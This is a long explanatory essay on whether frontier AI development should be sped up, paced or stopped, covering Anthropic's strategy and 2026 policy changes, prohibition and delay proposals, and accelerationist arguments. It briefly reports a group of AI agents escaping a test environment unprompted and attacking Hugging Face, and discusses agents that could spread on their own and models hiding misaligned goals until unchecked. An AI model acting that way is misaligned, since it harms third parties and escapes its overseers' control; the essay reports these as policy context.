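Anyone who distrusts the current leader can make this argument. Altman and Musk used it against Google, and Anthropic's founders then used it against OpenAI. In 2023 Musk announced another AI project, which he suggested might be the best path to safety. It became xAI, which now has one of the failing grades. Each founder may have been sincere, but even a careful new developer adds to the competition.

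In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Amodei's own company is winning that competition, and he does not think the industry should be left to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

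In a 2024 interview with TIME, Amodei answered, "We're not trying to say we're the good guys." He said Anthropic wanted to pull the industry to a point where every company could be good. This is a fair reply for the race to the top, because a rival can copy a useful safeguard without believing that its inventor is virtuous. It doesn't support "safe AI first", which depends on the winner actually being careful. Even the race to the top requires the leading company to keep its own standards when they become expensive.

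### The February 2026 policy change

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its scaling policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious list of measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

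Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, which also underlay its objection to pausing alone. It argued that if one company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

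Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could often no longer show that a model's risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act. US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any one company could put in place alone. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND describes security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

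Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. It also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. The new version kept existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund still criticise Anthropic for letting people believe that the pledge was binding, and they expect the change to make the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

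Other observers were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. According to its list of versions, Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

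The February reasoning is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. Anthropic expects its rivals to follow a good example, but it dropped its commitment to pause because it expected them not to pause too. Both expectations can be right if companies copy practices that are easy to adopt and refuse those that demand a large sacrifice. Anthropic's own policy sets a similar limit. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is comparable or lower, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. On those terms, a race to the top could spread published frameworks and filters against bioweapons questions through the whole industry without making any company slow down.

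### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center's announcement, as summarised in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), specifically accuses Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitment to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

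The signatories include Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement, so they can't all think Anthropic is moving too fast. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said they share a fear of a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That is an objection to the idea that a careful company should lead, so Anthropic could not answer it by showing that its safeguards are better than OpenAI's.

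The charges vary in strength. The signatories write that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, but the company announced the February change and published its reasons the same day. Its record on legislation is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to narrow a safety bill that the Center's political arm had sponsored, then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The charge about self-improvement is the hardest to answer, because Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision and has tried to show that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially.

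### Spending the lead

A lead can also give developers time to work on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk, an interview series, that if America were two years ahead of China, "maybe we can spend six months" of that making its own AI safe, though he admitted that the plan might be futile. The same share of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured would be a little over three weeks.

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has built or is about to build a model that could automate the work of large research teams, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last as long as Anthropic needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. It may never take effect, because OpenAI's best model came first or second in the November tests and Anthropic would find it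 hard to show that nobody else was close.

On 30 November Amodei made a more definite commitment that Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected these measures to hurt the company much.

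Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer extremely small. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous levels. One 14-day wait per generation would total 84 days. If each wait were as long as Amodei proposes for the law, the total would be 12 to 18 months. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait.

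Amodei calls the 14 days "a first small step", and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. There is some support for this. In 2022 the company held back its first Claude model to avoid setting off a race. It gave up a lead but gained very little, because OpenAI, its main rival, released ChatGPT that November and set off a race anyway.

### Signs of success and failure

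Amodei claims that Anthropic can make AI less dangerous than it would be if the company didn't exist. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so outsiders must judge the claim by how rivals respond to particular decisions. The most convincing evidence for the race to the top would be a competitor adopting a burdensome practice soon after Anthropic does, without a law or government agreement requiring it. OpenAI could provide such evidence by giving its assessors the access that Altman promised, or by adopting its own waiting period.

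If rivals publish more documents while the time between their models keeps shrinking, the strategy is failing at what matters most. Williams and Freund fear that rivals might also cite Anthropic's February decision as a reason to drop their own commitments to pause, which would be worse.

Anthropic's own conduct would also be informative, especially if it lost first place by keeping a promise. Its six-week delay is due to end in January 2027 at the earliest. If OpenAI moves clearly ahead before then, Anthropic will have to choose between finishing the delay and catching up.

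## Why do some say AI must be slowed or stopped now?

People who want AI slowed or stopped often say that the chance to do so will not last. They fear that AI could soon become too capable to restrain, or that the economy could come to depend on it so heavily that no government would dare to stop it. They ask for different things. Some want to prohibit superintelligence, some want to delay it until about 2040, and since July 2026 many people inside the AI companies have asked for pacing.

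### How the chance to stop could disappear

Today a government could halt much of frontier AI development by ordering a few companies to stop, but such orders would achieve little if AI systems could keep themselves running. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Curi, Mills and Fried's *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Recursive self-improvement could bring such agents sooner than people expect, because each model would help build the next before anyone had properly understood it.

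Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, warns that without a quick response "it's plausible that we won't get a chance to respond at all". Some campaigners would rather start with familiar problems such as deepfakes and work up to discussing superintelligence with the public over many years, but Soares doubts that they have that long.

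Others worry that stopping AI will become too expensive if governments wait. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that stopping would already cause a severe market correction and probably a recession, since AI investment supplied 20% to 40% of American economic growth in 2025. It argues that the United States could survive this now but would later depend on AI too much to stop, whatever the danger. The last claim seems too strong. In 2020 governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks because they feared a virus, and public alarm about AI may grow along with the industry. Still, the more expensive stopping becomes, the more likely governments are to wait for a disaster before they do it.

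A less familiar argument is that an agreement to stop will become harder to verify. Training a frontier model now takes an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide, so countries could check whether others were keeping their promise. But chips and algorithms keep improving. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding the equipment. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips now and the number halves every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough, and inspectors would be unlikely to find them. Nobody knows the real rate, but this is a reason to reach an agreement early even if AI never escapes human control.

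### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company announced a pause.

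Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

### Prohibition

The demand for a ban gained much wider support in October 2025 with the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed the statement that autumn, including five Nobel laureates. The total had passed 71,000 by July 2026. In a poll released with the statement,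 about two in three American adults said nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

The case for a ban is strongest if the first serious mistake would be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody could learn from one that killed everyone or put an AI permanently in charge. A person can accept this without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. Soares says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%. He argues that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed that way about its safety. A ban on superintelligence would also still let people use the AI they already have.

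Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, objected that the signatories had not explained how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate others to work out the details. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had already proposed a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research. He admits that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

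Deciding which systems a treaty should ban is also hard, because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. A cautious treaty would have to forbid systems well short of it, some of which might be useful and safe. The more of those systems the treaty banned, the more tempted governments would be to leave it.

Yudkowsky told *The New York Times* that anything less than an effective treaty shutting AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

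### Delay until 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that became famous in 2025 for its scenario *AI 2027*. That scenario ended either in human extinction or with a few people holding power permanently. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a proposal in the form of another scenario. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it for ten years.

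The agreement depends on controlling AI chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could jointly control the supply. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them into licensed data centres, where each country could inspect the other's work rather than having to trust the other. Kokotajlo's group thinks this would account for about 98.5% of the chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in a write-up of Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, report that the monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

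Development would continue under a limit on capability, which both countries would raise at the same time. Companies would publish how they train their models so that outsiders could check their safety work and less advanced companies could catch up. In the mid-2030s the countries would pause at AI about as good as the best human experts. They would keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. The pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved.

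In this scenario, the economy would roughly double every year, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans would have paid work.

Kokotajlo's group also worries about going too slowly, because arms control agreements fall apart. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country might also train a dangerous military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed, though the group thinks this would take more than a decade. So the delay would be useful only if researchers finished their work before it ended.

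If the agreement collapsed, the world could be worse off than before it. Kokotajlo says that countries might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and that the new race would be faster than the one they had stopped. He wants them to destroy the data centres built since the agreement if this happens. This is one of the least believable parts of the plan, because a government that had just begun to fear its rival would have a strong reason to keep its data centres.

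The group puts the chance of anything like its plan happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he thinks every alternative is worse. The proposal improves on a bare call for prohibition by explaining how each side could catch the other cheating and what researchers would do with the years they gained. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo said a good plan was worth recommending even to people who would probably ignore it.

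### Pacing

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz explains why so many people could sign the letter. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still want the ability to carry one out. This is an argument from option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Preparing the tools gives up little compared with a ban or a ten-year delay, and it would take too long to start during an emergency. Ball, who had complained that the 2025 statement lacked detail, signed this letter. He said he did not know whether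 a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

The signatories disagree about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the tools will not become excessive.

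Soares found the statement too timid. The signatories wrote that society might need time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but he thinks neither would help against a superintelligence that had begun improving itself. Mowshowitz also regretted the mild wording but thought it was needed to get so many senior people to sign.

About a week before the statement appeared, news broke that a group of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but OpenAI paused part of its frontier development.

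### September 2026

On Thursday 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which some in the industry greeted as the arrival of AGI. The same day five state legislators, the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework together, and outsiders would verify that they kept to it. The legislators wanted this cooperation to last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. They addressed the companies because they expected AI to move faster than government.

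On Sunday Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had built what it called an automated research intern.

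Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday. He wrote that his two former employers were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America could not pause because China would not.

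Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, and Berkowitz followed the reactions through the day. An hour after publication Musk wrote, "Dario is right," which was a surprise because hardly anyone from his AI company had signed the July statement. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and in an interview released that day he put off OpenAI's stock market listing because the company still had safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said Amodei's direction was right but the details needed work.

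Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, from which he learned how a large group of agents could behave. He thought a more capable group with similar faults could cause a catastrophe, and said that milder incidents of the same kind had happened at other companies, including his own.

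His plan has three steps. In the first, every frontier company gives outside evaluators the employee-like access that Anthropic has pledged, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, but would spend more time making each one safe.

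President Trump was unimpressed and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin doubted that agreement would lead to action, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance about the other. Some of that assurance was supposed to come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which a later section covers.

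### What would the extra time be for?

Amodei still thinks the 2023 letter was a mistake. He asked then, "What would you do with the extra time?" and he believes nobody had a good answer. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about the faults of more powerful systems. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in revealing ways, and he now thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

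The letter's signatories wanted companies and independent experts to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules that outside auditors could enforce. They also wanted governments to set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and fund safety research. None of this work required a model capable of deceiving people. More than three years later, employees of the same companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down.

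Amodei could rightly reply that governments didn't need a pause to start building those tools and couldn't have finished them in six months. A pause might have given the work some urgency, but the main failure after 2023 was that governments didn't prepare, which they could have done while companies kept training.

Amodei's answer could also be used to put off slowing down indefinitely, because if better models always make better subjects for research, next year's models will teach researchers more than this year's. His position therefore needs the further claim that the danger is now growing faster than researchers' knowledge. He does make this claim, and it rests more on his two reasons for changing his mind than on the comparison with bacteria.

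Kokotajlo thinks slowing down for a few months would achieve far too little. A capable AI that had picked up the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so researchers could not count on finding every fault by testing. They might also have to abandon a training run and start again with a different design, perhaps several times on the way to superintelligence. Safer methods may also be slower, and a company going at full speed could not use them.

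Kokotajlo and Amodei disagree less than their timetables suggest. Kokotajlo believes that even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research, but he hopes that a huge number of AI researchers, about as capable as people and reliably honest, could finish in a few years. Like Amodei, he therefore expects time to be worth more once better AI exists, but he wants an enforceable limit in place before anyone builds something smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares think extra time has value even if the research goes badly, because people stay alive for as long as nobody builds superintelligence.

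Amodei says the time could also be used for public debate about how society should use AI. This was as good a reason to slow down in 2023 as it is now.

### Are the warnings self-interested?

A company that warns of its product's terrifying power is also advertising that power. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay, and Karpf notes that the company was boasting to investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

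The marketing theory doesn't explain some of the evidence well. The Hugging Face attack was an embarrassing failure, and two outside non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published an account of it. AI shares fell in the week after the company heads called for a slowdown. Coxon gave up his job and told people not to trust the companies, which is unlikely to promote them. Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence for two decades and has no AI company to promote, although he and Soares are selling a book.

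Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect a financial motive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend investors' money at an enormous rate, and if every company slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing fits this theory, but it also fits his own explanation. The theory fits Anthropic less well, because by Karpf's account the company had just had two profitable quarters. However, critics can point to Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

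Wimbish and Dayen also call the proposed coordination a cartel. Competition law usually forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, whatever their reasons, and Amodei admits that some of what he wants is "legally challenging". An agreement on safety tests need not raise prices or shut out new companies, but one on the speed of development could do both. Wimbish and Dayen would rather the government enforced existing laws. Their objection does not depend on anyone's motives, since a cartel can do just as much damage when its members are sincere.

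On the evening Amodei's essay appeared, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any government told them to. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, their appeal would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies. Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week training delay partly meet his challenge, but they are too short to show what the company would do if caution required a larger sacrifice.

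Alex Bores, one of the five state legislators, suggested also looking at what companies lobby for. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company's position on a particular bill is easier to check than whether its chief executive is sincere.

Hardly any of this applies to the case for prohibition or for the 2040 plan, which would cost the leading companies a great deal. It also can't explain all the support for pacing. By one count in late July, 546 Anthropic employees, nearly 10% of the company's staff, had signed the employee statement, as had about 3% of OpenAI's staff and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Some of them may want to protect their employers, but signatories such as OpenAI's Leo Gao describe the companies' race as deadly.

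### Who should set the pace?

Karpf's main concern is who should decide how fast AI develops, and he does not want it to be Amodei. He thinks all three steps of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. For example, a rule requiring every company to run the tests Anthropic already runs would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic.

Karpf is especially doubtful about the outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI companies paid them well, they would depend on the companies they were judging, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen depended on the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them earned,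 many would soon apply for the engineers' jobs.

Amodei can fairly answer that he wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and that in June he asked for government to have the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. Karpf's objection is strongest before any such law exists, because until then Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can ask them to leave.

The other proposals would give the decision to different people. The 2025 statement would require both scientists and the public to agree before anyone could build superintelligence. The 2040 plan would let the American and Chinese governments set the limit and give the rest of the world little say. The state legislators insisted that their framework was no substitute for government action, but they asked the laboratories to negotiate the pace among themselves and let outsiders only check it.

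## What do calls to speed up and calls to stop have in common?

Accelerationists and campaigners for a ban both warn of mass death and have little patience with people who would rather wait and see. Accelerationists think delay is the emergency because people die every day of diseases that more advanced AI might cure. In their view, anyone who slows AI down is letting those people die. Campaigners for a ban say that everyone may die if development continues.

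### What delay might cost

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued for speeding up AI development in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He also expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

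A response in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. Some proposals would now slow medical research, because a worldwide ban on large training runs would hold back general-purpose models that medical researchers use. Andreessen's manifesto doesn't take into account the lives AI might end.

Twenty years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had calculated a far larger loss from delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he supposed that people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimated that it has about 10 trillion stars, each able to support about 10 billion people. Every second of delay would forfeit more than 10 trillion possible lives.

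Bostrom concluded that this argument favours caution, though it seems to favour haste overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving late wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years, so Bostrom reckoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, at least to someone who wants as many good lives as possible.

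Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now, which changes the answer to when superintelligence should be developed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have an operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will.

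In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of healthy people in their early twenties, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would fall to about 33%.

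The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares runs, put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Even with a 90% chance of extinction, Bostrom's formula gives people an average of 140 more years if someone launches superintelligence now. That average combines a 90% chance that everyone dies at once with a 10% chance that people live for many centuries, so nobody would be likely to live for about 140 years.

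Bostrom grants that few people would risk their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. When he accounts for this kind of caution, and for researchers making AI safer in the meantime, a delay of months or a few years often comes out best in his models. He advises reaching the capability quickly and then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His openness to delay separates him from Andreessen, who treats any slowdown as a killing.

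The daily death toll is also higher than the number of deaths a day's delay in AI would cause. The delay causes deaths only if it makes a cure arrive later. If clinical trials or a shortage of hospitals are holding up the cure, the same people would die even without the delay in AI. Bostrom himself expects that AI just short of human level would not reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach patients around the world.

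Some people would bear much more of the harm than others, whatever its total. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. They have less to lose, and many of them can't wait ten years for a safer version.

Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who found Anthropic's 14-day wait so short, was appalled by Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead!* he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom had already written in a preface that he had set that analysis aside to keep the paper from growing even longer, and that readers shouldn't fixate on the numbers. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for which question he chose to answer first, and fears that powerful people, including Dario Amodei, will read the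 paper as permission to hurry.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. The comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission and superintelligence would put everyone at risk. An accelerationist can correctly answer that dying patients haven't consented to a ban either, but delaying a risky treatment leaves them with the illness they already had, while launching superintelligence exposes healthy people to a new danger.

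### The same steps in opposite directions

Arguments for speeding up and for stopping both use the language of death. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", is also MIRI's slogan, and MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes superintelligence as "a global suicide bomb". Bostrom replies to the title that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone alive today would then die of something else. Andreessen writes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die".

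The likeness goes beyond the vocabulary. The table compares the two arguments, mainly as Andreessen and MIRI make them.

| Question | Speed up | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| How soon? | At once, because people are dying every day | Before anyone builds superintelligence |
| What would people lose for good? | Lives that AI could have saved | Every human life, and all later generations |
| Who must act? | Entrepreneurs and investors, with governments out of their way | Governments, through a worldwide ban |
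| What happens by default? | Stagnation and needless death | Extinction |
| Who must prove their case? | Anyone who wants to slow AI down | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence |
| What happens to ordinary procedure? | Regulators give up precautionary rules | Governments take tight control of what developers need to build AI |

Both camps call for immediate action, but only the campaigners for a ban have a threshold in mind. If MIRI is right, stopping is possible only until someone builds superintelligence. The deaths Andreessen attributes to delay mount up steadily, with no date after which building AI would be pointless for humanity as a whole, although someone with a fatal illness does face a deadline.

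Much of the dispute is about what to do while there is little direct evidence about superintelligence. Andreessen rejects the precautionary principle, the idea that a possibly dangerous technology should be held back until there is good reason to think it safe. He calls it "deeply immoral" and blames it for the failure to build more nuclear power stations. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for the opposite rule. If the evidence stays inconclusive, development would continue under Andreessen's rule and stop under the statement's.

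The camps differ most in how they treat ordinary procedure. Andreessen wants fewer checks on developers. MIRI wants new and intrusive controls, and wants governments to start building an "off-switch", the systems needed to enforce a halt, before they have decided to call one. The 2025 signatories make public support a condition for lifting their ban, which would give the public more say than it has now. A government might still impose the ban hastily, but there would be plenty of time for deliberation once it was in force.

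Amodei has used urgency on both sides. Early in 2026 he ended his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with "We have no time to lose", a line that Häggström quotes as a sign of recklessness. Amodei still insisted then on pushing AI's capabilities forward. By September he thought time was even shorter, and he asked the industry to slow down.

### Two studies of how people talk about AI

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded to study AI's effects on marginalised communities. It examines each text's picture of the future, its view of society, the role it gives to science, and how much power it leaves people to change course.

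Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as more or less fixed unless people act as each recommends. MIRI expects extinction without global controls. Andreessen expects prosperity if markets are free and stagnation if they aren't. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequality unless communities take power over it. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this pattern "critical juncture logic", in which everything depends on one drastic intervention. They worry that this logic makes gradual and experimental policies look inadequate before anyone has tried them.

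The comparison is useful, but "deterministic", their word for all three texts, is too strong. MIRI writes that extinction is "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics isn't a fatalist, and the warning may be correct. One text per group is also a small sample, and Andreessen's is extreme. Bostrom's 2026 paper, which is partly accelerationist, recommends neither full speed nor a ban.

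Oldenburg and Papyshev also see the same habits of thought in government policy. Their examples include the fixed risk categories of the European Union's AI Act and a 2025 order in which President Trump said America must "act decisively" to keep its lead. They acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, so they can't show that the manifestos influenced anyone.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) collected 371,312 newspaper articles published between 2018 and mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Software grouped words that appeared in similar contexts into topics, which the researchers then labelled. The five words closest to the Twitter topic they labelled "existential risk" included "destroy", "wipe out" and "utopia".

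They also carried out 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part in both years, so there were 44 participants. The interviewers asked about the topics the software had found and let people raise their own.

One of the main disagreements was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. People who discussed the morality of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, seldom both. Some wanted regulators to act sooner, and others thought ethics was already settled or not their concern. One participant said he stopped listening completely when he heard words like "catastrophic", so emergency framing can lose some of the people it is meant to rouse.

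Many participants also struggled to keep up. When asked in 2023 what he expected from the future, one who worked on AI policy joked that he had trouble "thinking beyond the weekend". Anthis and colleagues suggest that people cope by simplifying, and that a warning can lose its point as a result. Someone might warn that superintelligence is coming, so governments must regulate it, but investors remember only that it is coming and invest more. They give the example of Sam Altman, who has called Yudkowsky critical to the decision to start OpenAI. They did not measure how often this happens.

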